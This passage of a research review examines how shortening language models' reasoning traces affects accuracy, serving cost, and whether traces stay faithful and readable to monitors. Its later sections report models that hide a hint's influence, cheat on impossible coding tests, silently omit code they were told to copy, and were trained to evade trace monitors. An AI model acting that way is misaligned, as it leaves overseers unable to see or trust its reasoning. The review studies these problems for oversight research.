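In arithmetic, how much accuracy falls depends on how long the traces were to begin with. Qwen3-8B normally used 769 tokens per GSM8K problem, and halving that in the six-question test lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. The small Llama model that Xie and colleagues trained with a plain length penalty gave much shorter responses to begin with. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the penalty cut its responses from 40 tokens to 17, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 54.3%.

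Good training can make traces very short on MATH-500. *ExpThink* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that gradually tightens its length target, brought Qwen3-8B down to 756 tokens with 94.2% accuracy. In tests by Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, the unmodified model used 3,449 tokens and scored 95.9%. The two studies used different settings, but the comparison suggests that the model can solve most of these problems with less than a quarter of its usual text.

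On AIME problems, less of the trace can be cut without losing accuracy. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of Qwen3-32B's traces on the 2024 exam, accuracy was 13% with the first quarter, 33% with the first half and 60% with the first three-quarters. These figures closely followed the share of problems for which the kept text already contained the answer. Cutting off the end is a crude way to shorten a trace, though, since a model trained to be brief might reach the answer sooner. Even so, Nohara and colleagues found that two small models kept improving on the 2025 AIME as their responses grew longer.

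### Code

For short programs, much of the trace seems unnecessary. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, ran Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, five times each, on three sets of Python tasks:

| Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP Pro, short functions | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| HumanEval Pro, short functions | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| BugsInPy, bugs from real projects | 3.5% | 7.9% |

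The gain on MBPP Pro was not statistically significant, although the model typically used more than 2,000 reasoning tokens per task. On one HumanEval Pro task, it wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a 12-line function.

Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, write a program from all or part of each trace from four reasoning models. Using only the first half of a trace made no statistically significant difference. But they ran 180 such comparisons and applied a strict correction for chance findings, so the test could have missed small losses.

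Harder programming problems depend more on reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and by 30 on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested shorter traces on LiveCodeBench. The researchers changed only what surrounded the problem in the prompt, which made the models reason less without being asked to:

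| Context | Qwen3.5-27B | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem alone | 87% (22,837 tokens) | 89% (10,666 tokens) |
| Long irrelevant text | 85% (17,429 tokens) | 88% (7,173 tokens) |
| Later in a conversation | 81% (6,222 tokens) | 83% (6,156 tokens) |

Cutting a quarter to a third of the tokens reduced both models' accuracy only slightly. Qwen3.5-27B lost 6 points of accuracy when its traces became 73% shorter, although the added text may have caused some of that loss.

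Li, Duo and colleagues found that shorter traces can also raise accuracy on the same benchmark, because more programs fit within the token limit.

### State tracking and planning

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, turned the shuffled cups into a problem about people swapping rooms. Each document lists five people and their rooms, followed by up to 1,000 swaps. The model has to say where everyone ends up, without running code. Two of the models that solved all five of the longest documents used these median numbers of reasoning tokens:

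| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3,092 | 2,389 |
| 300 | 9,037 | 8,169 |
| 1,000 | 27,661 | 15,534 |

Sonnet used about 30 tokens per swap at every length, so its token use grew steadily with the number of swaps, as the theory predicts. GPT-6.1 Sol used only 16 per swap on the longest documents, so some of Sonnet's text was probably unnecessary.

Only three of the ten models solved the task for all five of the longest documents. Four solved it for none, and one of those, Nemotron 3 Ultra, reached its limit of 32,768 tokens each time without giving an answer. A limit that is ample for most mathematics problems can therefore be too small for long documents.

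In a related test with abstract rearrangements of five items, Qwen3.8-27B had to combine only two rearrangements. It was right 3 times out of 100 without written steps and 96 times with them. The theory cannot explain this failure, because a fixed number of layers is enough to combine two rearrangements. The model had apparently not learned to do it in one pass, and usually gave the latest rearrangement as its answer.

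The necessary steps can, however, take place outside the trace. When Lee had seven of the models list each swap and used a simple program to apply the swaps, all seven solved every document.

Evidence on planning is weaker. Lee's test only requires a model to follow given moves, which is easier than choosing them. The path-finding puzzles of Mirtaheri and colleagues, in which many short attempts could not replace a long one, are closer to planning. But neither study trained a model to plan with progressively shorter traces, and puzzles with clear rules leave out much of what makes real plans difficult.

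### Careful checking of long text

A length penalty can also change how a model approaches a task. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on mathematics problems using Arora and Zanette's reward, with the penalty strength a set to 0.4. They then asked the model to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained only one, "independant".

The original model checked the text word by word and gave the right count in 94 of 100 attempts. After training, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its wrong attempts, the trained model considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes. There were about 8 such attempts, nearly as many as the 10 correct answers lost after training. The model chose this shortcut at the start of the trace, but it went back to checking each word when the prompt told it to think step by step.

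A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test used only one text, one mistake and a small model. Still, the result shows how a penalty learned on mathematics can affect a task where every word matters.

A more heavily penalised version of the same model took a different kind of shortcut with code. The researchers asked it to move one function out of a class (a unit of related code) and return the whole class. On two of the tasks, the model often made the change and then stopped before copying the rest. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed a change, accuracy recovered. The model only had to copy the code it left out, but a user who pasted the result into a program would still have lost working code.

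Longer documents, such as contracts and medical records, would be a more useful test, particularly if they contained several mistakes of different kinds.

### When traces help in logic

In logic, how much a reasoning trace helps depends on the kind of problem. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) introduces a set of more than 23 million logical statements, each with a proof that it is true or false. The paper describes groups of statements by their depth (the number of steps in a proof) and breadth (the number of different statements of a given size). It calls broad, shallow groups "boules", after the round loaf, and narrow, deep ones "baguettes".

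The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each model, one to write the proof before its verdict and the other to give the verdict directly. They trained both on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

Writing the proof generally helped on the two broad groups. On the two narrow groups, the direct models did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 50-point gap was on the deepest group, which uses variations of the pigeonhole principle. Under this principle, if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must contain two pigeons. Proofs of such statements can be extremely long.

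This can happen even though, in theory, the deepest problems should need written steps the most. The theory only establishes that a suitable trace exists, and a model still has to learn to write it correctly at lengths it never saw in training. The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but they often failed to finish on deep problems. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the work, Harvard's Kempner Institute suggests that long traces also dilute the information a model needs for the right answer.

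The direct models also had an easier task, because they only had to choose between true and false. The proofs came from a fixed search procedure and included its dead ends, so the models could not develop their own shorter style through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that a long trace can hurt accuracy, but not that a shorter proof would have worked.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

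In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which more reasoning makes models less accurate. In the simplest, the prompt says that the user has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are (always 2).

With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As the thinking budget increased, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the irrelevant text was Python code, it fell to about 80%. In the traces, the simple answer comes up first, followed by a return to the irrelevant details and attempts to use them. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

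Gema and colleagues also tested the models without setting a reasoning length, sampling five responses to each question and ranking them from shortest to longest. When questions included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, since confusion can also make responses longer. For example, on logic puzzles with no set length, longer responses were less accurate for most models, but a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy for several models and had no clear effect on most of the others.

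The effect also seems limited to certain tasks. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests. When models predicted students' grades, they gave more weight to misleading details as they reasoned longer, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Training can also change how reasoning length affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Before training, its accuracy collapsed as reasoning grew longer. After training with rewards for the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens.

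The gains on OneWordQA and StrategyQA are newer evidence that less reasoning can help, even on ordinary questions without planted distractions. But the gains were largest for the weaker models, and answering several questions together may have helped in ways other than reducing the reasoning.

### An experiment that would settle the question

These studies shorten traces in different ways and start from different lengths, so their losses are hard to compare. A better experiment would train copies of one model to produce traces at several fractions of their original length, such as 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%, and test every copy on all of these tasks. Training another copy with the same reinforcement learning but no length penalty would separate the effect of shorter traces from that of further training.

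The researchers would first sort the problems by difficulty, using the original model's success rate and trace length over many attempts. They would also need a token limit high enough that no version ran out of space, or the shorter traces would gain an unfair advantage. For the shuffled cups, they could set the difficulty by varying the number of swaps. If the written steps are necessary, each version should start to fail when its tokens per swap fall below some minimum, whatever the number of swaps. If most of the text is redundant, accuracy should stay level until the trace is very short.

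Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues have come closest to showing which problems lose accuracy when traces are shortened. They tested several trace lengths and broke down the results by how much reasoning each question normally takes. Their questions did not cover programming, planning, state tracking or long documents, and they tested a leading commercial model only on GPQA. When each prompt contained ten questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 points on problems it had solved in all three attempts when asked one at a time.

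## How much compute, time and context shorter traces save

Removing 40% of a trace's tokens rarely cuts compute, waiting time or memory by exactly 40%, because the prompt and the final answer usually stay the same length and some tokens take more compute to generate than others. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running the model at home and asking it for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. It took 21 minutes to generate 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output. At the same speed, halving the reasoning trace would have saved about 44% of the time, because the model would still have had to write the drawing.

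### Reading the prompt and writing the trace

A model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which is called prefill. It then generates the trace and the answer one token at a time, which is called decode.

Decode is slow mainly because of memory traffic. During prefill, the graphics card loads each weight from memory and uses it for many prompt tokens at once. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, 2026) points out that during decode, the card has to load every weight again for each new token. For Qwen3-8B, that means moving 16 gigabytes to write one token, or about four characters. A card that moves 2,000 gigabytes per second needs 8 milliseconds for this, much longer than the arithmetic takes. The same card might read a 4,000-token prompt in a fifth of a second, the time it needs to write about 25 tokens.

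Servers reduce this overhead by batching, which means generating the next token for several users each time the card loads the weights. The card still has to load each user's cache separately, and the memory available for caches limits the batch size (*SLIM*, 2026). Larger batches therefore produce more text in total but make each user wait longer for the next token (*SiFAR*, 2026). In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), the energy for each decode step fell as the batch grew but levelled off at about four requests, while the energy for reading each prompt token stayed constant.

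### Halving a 16,000-token trace

Suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens and a method shortens the trace from 16,000 tokens to 8,000. Each new token reads the cache entries of the whole prompt and of the trace so far, so the total is about

entries read = P × N + N² / 2

where P is the length of the prompt and N the length of the trace. For the long trace this gives 64 million + 128 million, and for the short one 32 million + 32 million. An entry here means one token's keys and values in all layers, and the sizes are for Qwen3-8B. The final answer is left out.

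| | 16,000-token trace | 8,000-token trace | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt tokens read | 4,000 | 4,000 | None |
| Tokens written | 16,000 | 8,000 | −50% |
| Cache entries read | 192 million | 64 million | −67% |
| Peak cache | 20,000 entries (2.9 GB) | 12,000 entries (1.8 GB) | −40% |
| Context left in a 32,000-token window | 12,000 | 20,000 | +67% |

Halving a trace cuts cache reads by more than half because it removes the later tokens, which require the most reads. The reduction would be 75% without a prompt and just over 50% with a very long one. Peak cache size falls by less than half because the prompt stays in memory.

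The total saving depends on how many users share the weights. These times assume that the card moves 2,000 gigabytes per second, that memory traffic is the only limit, and that all the traces in a batch start together:

| Traces in the batch | Time with 16,000 tokens each | Time with 8,000 tokens each | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 142 seconds | 69 seconds | −52% |
| 16 | 354 seconds | 139 seconds | −61% |

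With one user, nearly all the memory traffic comes from the weights, so time falls roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. With 16 users, most of the traffic comes from the caches, so the saving is larger. Shorter traces also leave room for more users. If the card has 80 gigabytes of memory and the weights take 16, the remaining 64 gigabytes can hold 21 of the larger caches or 36 of the smaller ones.

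Measurements on real servers also show that later tokens use more energy. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran four reasoning models with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high at the end of the longest responses as in the first 8,000 tokens. By then the caches had grown so large that the server could run only 19% to 37% as many responses at once, while the cards still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power.

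On a busy server, one user's trace also delays other users. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) studies this problem. In the standard queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, if requests take an average of 60 seconds to process and the server is busy 80% of the time, each new request waits an average of 240 seconds. If the average request takes 30 seconds instead, the server is busy 40% of the time and the average wait falls to 20 seconds. Real servers handle many requests at once, so the effect is usually smaller.

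Saving context matters most when the window is small. When Willison first ran the model, the program's default window was 8,192 tokens, and the model used all of it reasoning about ordinary requests.

### From tokens to money

Customers usually pay a fixed price per token, regardless of how much compute the token takes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which include the trace. In the example above, the prompt would cost 0.8 cents and the trace 16 cents, so halving the trace would cut the bill by 48%. If the prompt were a 100,000-token document, halving the trace would cut the bill by only 22%.

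Input can be a large part of the bill even when output tokens are expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the model generated 42 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, the testing company's combined set of benchmarks, and the whole run cost $3,013. At $50 per million tokens, the output accounted for $2,100, so halving the output would have saved about 35% of the total cost.

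Price changes can outweigh changes in length. On the same index, GPT-6 Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost 75% more per task because its prices were 2.5 times as high. Artificial Analysis also reported in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Sol used 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task. OpenAI had kept the same prices except for a larger discount on cached input, so the saving must have come from the input.

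Input matters most for agents, which read their earlier context again at every turn. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns and writes a 1,000-token trace in each. A tool adds 3,000 tokens to the context between turns, and the software drops old traces. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, with a 95% discount on cached input, the costs are:

| | 1,000-token traces | 500-token traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input (147,000 tokens) | $0.29 | $0.29 |
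| Cached input (3.5 million tokens) | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| Traces | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Total | $1.15 | $0.90 |

Halving the traces saves 22%. If the agent then plans less carefully and needs five more turns, the saving shrinks to about 10%, because the total input grows with roughly the square of the number of turns. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) shows a similar relation on a test of long office projects, where Claude Opus 5 took about twice as many turns as Grok 4.6 and read about four times as many input tokens.

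### Costs that token counts leave out

Reports of shorter traces often omit several other costs:

- Trial answers can take more time than early exit saves, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested DEER.
- A method may save less on a busy server than in a test with one request at a time. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that a few "straggler" requests run long after the rest of their batch has finished. If a method shortens easy traces but leaves the longest one unchanged, the batch finishes no sooner.
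- Retraining has to pay for itself. If it costs $5,000 and saves a cent per answer, it breaks even after 500,000 answers.
- A wrong answer may lead the user to try again. If a method cuts tokens by 30% but lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the average number of tokens needed to get a right answer rises by 5%. This assumes that the user notices every mistake and that each attempt has the same chance of success.

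### Measures of efficiency

The fairest way to test a shortening method is to compare token counts at equal accuracy. If a method lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%, researchers should compare it with the original model at a lower effort setting that also scores 88%. This takes more work because they have to test each model at several lengths.

Tokens per correct answer is easier to calculate, since it is the average number of tokens divided by the accuracy. But it doesn't account for any harm from a wrong answer beyond the tokens used to generate it.

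Other measures combine accuracy and length in one score. TITE, the score for early-exit methods, is one example. Another is OckScore, which Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, define as

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(tokens / 10,000 + 1)

where accuracy is a percentage, "tokens" is the average length of a response, and ln is the natural logarithm. Cutting responses from 80,000 tokens to 40,000 adds 5.9 points, so the score improves even if accuracy falls by 5 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use, but the formula fixes the exchange rate in advance.

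Measured latency, the time a user waits, includes delays that the other measures leave out. It also depends on the hardware, batch size and software, so results from different servers are hard to compare.

Two invented models show how the measures can disagree:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Tokens per answer | 12,000 | 7,500 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 13,333 | 12,500 |
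| OckScore | 82.1 | 54.4 |
| Tokens written per second | 150 | 75 |
| Time per answer | 80 seconds | 100 seconds |

Model B uses fewer tokens per correct answer, although it is wrong four times in ten. Model A has the higher OckScore and is faster.

### Independent measurements

Real models also change places when the measure changes. OckBench has 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. These results are for models from the first half of 2026, and the costs cover output only:

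| Model and effort | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Cost of 200 answers | OckScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 | $79.60 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 | 60.1 |

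DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at almost the same accuracy, but cost half as much. It had the lowest OckScore and the lowest cost of the six models. The gaps in length are probably wider than in ordinary use, because Du and colleagues chose the questions on which models' token counts differed most.

A small model can use more compute than a large one if it generates many more tokens. On OckBench, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and 21.5% accuracy, while the largest Qwen3.5 model averaged 26,200 tokens and 67.5%. The large model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so the small model needed more than twice as much compute per answer, roughly estimated as parameters times tokens.

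A model that generates more tokens can still be cheaper and faster. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini matched Qwen3.8 27B's Intelligence Index score with about 38% more output tokens, but cost $0.59 per task instead of $3.53 and took 9.0 minutes instead of 38.2. Inkling 2 Mini uses about a fifth as many parameters per token, even counting three passes through its looped layers.

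Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) says looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. The comparison with Qwen does not show this saving, but it does not rule it out, because the two models differ in much more than looping.

Token counts are also an unreliable guide to energy use. Yang and Armour measured 86 open models on seven benchmarks and found that ranking models by token count put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy. Two models that wrote almost the same number of tokens differed in energy use by a factor of 23. For the same model on the same hardware, however, length has a large effect. Switching on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the combined score by a median of 4.5 points.

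OpenAI's latest models show how hard it is to tell whether using fewer tokens makes a model worse. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that both models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis largely supports this in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the index, and at most levels of performance, an OpenAI model used the fewest output tokens. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a set of coding tests, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions.

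Other outside data suggest that the new models reason less. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a blog post by the developer of a site where models compete on real tasks, reports that both models wrote far fewer reasoning tokens than their opponents on the same tasks, while their predecessors had written close to the normal number. Neither source tests whether the shorter reasoning caused the missing facts.

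### Models retrained for brevity

Some companies take an open model, train it to reason more briefly and release the result. BottleCap AI did this with Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. According to BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap* (2026), the retrained model used 38.9% fewer thinking tokens on average across twelve benchmarks, and average accuracy fell by 0.15 points, from 75.18% to 75.03%. The figures are the company's own. Six of the twelve results show how much the savings varied:

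| Benchmark | Thinking tokens | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongBench v2, long documents | 9,486 → 2,934 | −69.1% | +1.45 points |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 6,519 → 2,655 | −59.3% | −4.00 points |
| GPQA, science | 7,699 → 4,284 | −44.4% | −0.96 points |
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 14,766 → 8,963 | −39.3% | +0.52 points |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 11,560 → 8,375 | −27.6% | −0.02 points |
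| τ²-bench, customer-service agent | 4,374 → 3,466 | −20.8% | −0.53 points |

Traces shrank most on long documents, where they are often a small part of the bill. If a document has 100,000 tokens and output costs five times as much as input, the 59% cut on AA-LCR lowers the bill by only about 15%. Accuracy also fell most clearly on AA-LCR.

Some of the reduction came from the retrained model getting stuck repeating itself less often than the original. On one mathematics competition, this happened in 4.5% of its responses, compared with 17.0% for the original model. Such responses can run until they reach the token limit, so preventing them saves many tokens without removing useful reasoning.

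BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B*, which covers an earlier model in the series, reports 45.8% fewer thinking tokens and a fall in average accuracy from 81.5% to 80.7%. An outside test of that model, *90-Run Benchmark Compares ThinkingCap, Fable Fusion, and Stock Qwen3.6-27B*, found 34% fewer thinking tokens on agent tasks. The retrained model was the fastest of the three on most tasks, but the original was more reliable. The test split only 90 runs among three models, which is too few to measure the difference in reliability precisely.

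Caveling-2-Mini is a version of Inkling 2 Mini retrained by a company called Caveman. In Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026), the company reports these results for nine benchmarks:

| Effort setting | Change in reasoning tokens | Share of original accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xhigh | −43.1% | 100.5% |
| Low | −26.4% | 95.6% |

The loss at low effort suggests that the original model's traces were already short at that setting and had less that could be cut without hurting results. The figures also come from the model's maker, and most of the benchmarks were run only once.

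The company estimates that the model finishes its answers 1.71 times as fast at xhigh effort. It also timed both models as they built two versions of a small video game, including the time to fix errors. Caveling used 50.2% fewer tokens and took 53% less time (19.5 minutes instead of 41.3). This result is close to the worked example for a single user, although Caveman treats the two tasks as an illustration.

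The size of the saving depends on which tokens a report counts. On a simpler coding task, Caveling cut thinking from 778 tokens to 48, or 94%, but total output fell by 78% because both models also wrote a 149-token answer.

### What a convincing report would include

A convincing claim of savings would give enough detail for a reader to work out the effect on their own costs:

- The number of tokens in the prompts, traces, answers and any trial answers, counted separately.
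- Accuracy on each kind of task over repeated runs, with the margin of error.
- A comparison with the original model at lower effort settings. If the original can save as many tokens at the same accuracy, retraining adds nothing.
- The token limit and the share of responses that reached it. In Yang and Armour's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four models on the 2026 AIME with a limit of 32,000 tokens and first with the highest limit.
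- Measured time and energy on named hardware, both for a single user and on a busy server.
- For agents, the number of turns, the total input and the cost per completed task, including failed attempts.
- The cost of any retraining and the number of requests needed to recover it.

Someone other than the maker should then repeat the test on new tasks, including long documents and agent work, where a large cut in the trace may save little and missing a detail can have serious consequences.

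## Whether shorter traces still show how the model reasoned

A shorter trace takes less compute to generate, but it may show less about how the model reached its answer. This matters to companies that search traces for signs of cheating, deception or bias. A length penalty could remove the evidence they need, or it could remove only repetition and make the evidence easier to find. Experiments support both possibilities, partly because they measure different things.

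### Following a trace and trusting it

A person may be able to follow a trace that does not state what drove the answer. Suppose the prompt for the jacket problem also contains the sentence "The shop assistant thinks the full price was 80 dollars", and the model simply adopts that figure. It could write any of these traces:

| Trace | Easy to follow | States what drove the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
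| 60 is 75% of the full price, and 60 / 0.75 = 80. | Yes | No |
| The assistant thinks it was 80, so the answer is 80. | Yes | Yes |
| asst 80, ans 80 | Less so | Yes |

The first trace looks the most convincing but is the least faithful. A length penalty could encourage it, because a sentence about the assistant adds tokens without making the answer more correct. But the penalty could also encourage the second trace, because inventing an independent justification can take many sentences and acknowledging an influence takes only one.

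### The hint test

Researchers often measure faithfulness by planting a hint. Arora and Zanette did this with 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU:

1. The model answers the question normally.
2. It answers again with a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D".
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They calculate the share of those traces that mention the hint.

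They counted a mention whenever the trace contained a word such as "Stanford" or "Professor". These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, where a is the strength of their length penalty:

| Model | Switched answers with a mention of the hint |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 62.2% |
| a = 0.05 | 58.3% |
| a = 0.1 | 48.0% |
| a = 0.2 | 51.8% |
| a = 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Model without reasoning training | 30.1% |

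The penalised models mentioned the hint less often than the original, but more often than a model that had never learned to reason at length. The table has no result for training without a penalty (a = 0), so some of the drop may come from the extra reinforcement learning.

The study that gave Qwen3-4B the spelling test reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter scoring rule. Another language model judged whether each trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. If the model wrote that the professor favoured D but that it should work independently, the trace no longer counted as faithful. Under this rule, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty in Arora and Zanette's models, in Qwen3-4B and in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

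The same researchers also scored Arora and Zanette's models by mentions alone and largely reproduced the original figures. The scoring rule therefore explains much of the disagreement. An invented example with 100 switched answers shows how both results can be true:

| Content of the trace | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the hint as a reason | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to reason independently | 42 | 21 |
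| Does not mention the hint | 38 | 49 |
| Score for mentions | 62% | 51% |
| Score for stated reliance | 20% | 30% |

After training, this model is more open about relying on the hint in some cases, but more of its traces don't mention the hint at all. A reader who only wants to know that a hint was present would prefer the traces from before training, while one who wants the trace to explain the answer would prefer those from after.

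### Whether shorter length explains the rise

Shorter traces might score better only because the original model's short traces were already more faithful. The researchers checked this by weighting the original model's faithfulness at each length by the share of the trained model's traces that had that length.

Suppose the original model is faithful in 30% of short traces and 10% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, so its overall score is 20%. If training makes 90% of its traces short and changes nothing else, the score should rise to 28%. If it rises to 40% instead, length explains 8 of the 20 points, and the other 12, or 60%, are unexplained. In the experiment, the unexplained share was about 59% for Qwen3-4B with the strongest penalty.

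The researchers did not find the cause, but a second test suggests that training changed more than the length of the traces. They showed the model its trace and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked the reverse, to offset any tendency to answer yes. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to acknowledge using it. This remained true when it read a trace written by the original model.

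The result may not hold for much shorter traces, because every version of Qwen3-4B was most faithful within the same range of lengths, and a stronger penalty could push traces below that range. In another test from the same experiments, a judge reading the trace could not detect when the penalised model had left out code that it should have copied.

Under both scoring rules, hint tests count only the questions on which a model switches its answer. Training can change which questions those are, so the score can change even if the model describes its reasoning in the same way as before.

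Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. By other measures, many of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful, more than half of them in some models. The paper also found that models mention the hint much more often when given larger inference budgets. If a trace can be incomplete without being false, an omitted hint is weaker evidence of deception, but a monitor still cannot find an influence that the trace omits.

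### What longer traces reveal to a monitor

A model can switch to a hinted answer by chance, because it does not always give the same answer to the same question. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, allows for this by comparing many attempts with and without the hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. A monitor, here another language model that looks for the hint's influence, gets the maximum detection score if it flags at least 71% of those answers.

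Their overall score also penalises false alarms:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of relevant cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of relevant cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.25 for one that guesses at random.

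The tests take three forms:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as a hint or the user's opinion, and check whether the monitor can detect its influence.
- Process tests use problems with few known solutions. Experts listed three ways to calculate the speed of a particle called a muon, for example, and the monitor looks for one of them in the trace behind a correct answer.
- Outcome tests look for behaviour that the result itself reveals. If a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and its trace should contain evidence of that.

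OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises results from 13 such evaluations. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read the trace also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answer. But even with longer traces, monitorability was very low on a set of personal stories that tested whether a model would side with the user.

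Most of this evidence on length comes from running the same models at different effort settings, so it doesn't establish what happens when a penalty trains a model to be brief. While OpenAI trained o3 and a version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max with reinforcement learning, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, largely following the number of thinking tokens. o3 became less monitorable on two of the hint tests during training, and Guan and colleagues think this was likely because its reasoning on those tests got shorter.

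Another experiment shows that monitorability depends on more than trace length. Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. At first, monitorability fell mainly because the traces became much shorter, but it kept falling after their length had stabilised.

A developer can recover some of the lost evidence by using more compute, for example by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a larger model at low effort. OpenAI found that this made the model much easier to monitor with only a small loss of ability, and calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax".

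The other option is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, and have the monitor read the new trace as well. This helped most at low effort. Reading only the answer to the follow-up helped less. A company could therefore keep traces short in ordinary use and request more reasoning when a case needs closer inspection.

These results may be biased because all the monitors were OpenAI models, which might interpret traces from other OpenAI models more accurately than traces from other developers' models.

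### Length penalties tested directly

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think with three kinds of length pressure. The methods were ThinkPrune (which cuts off rollouts at a fixed limit), L1 and the length reward from Kimi k1.5. They tested L1 at three budgets, which gave 15 combinations of model and method.

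They measured faithfulness by how well a trace helps another model predict what the reasoning model will do next. The predictor sees one question and the reasoning model's answer, then predicts its answer to a similar question. It does this once without the trace and once with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

If the trace raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 33%.

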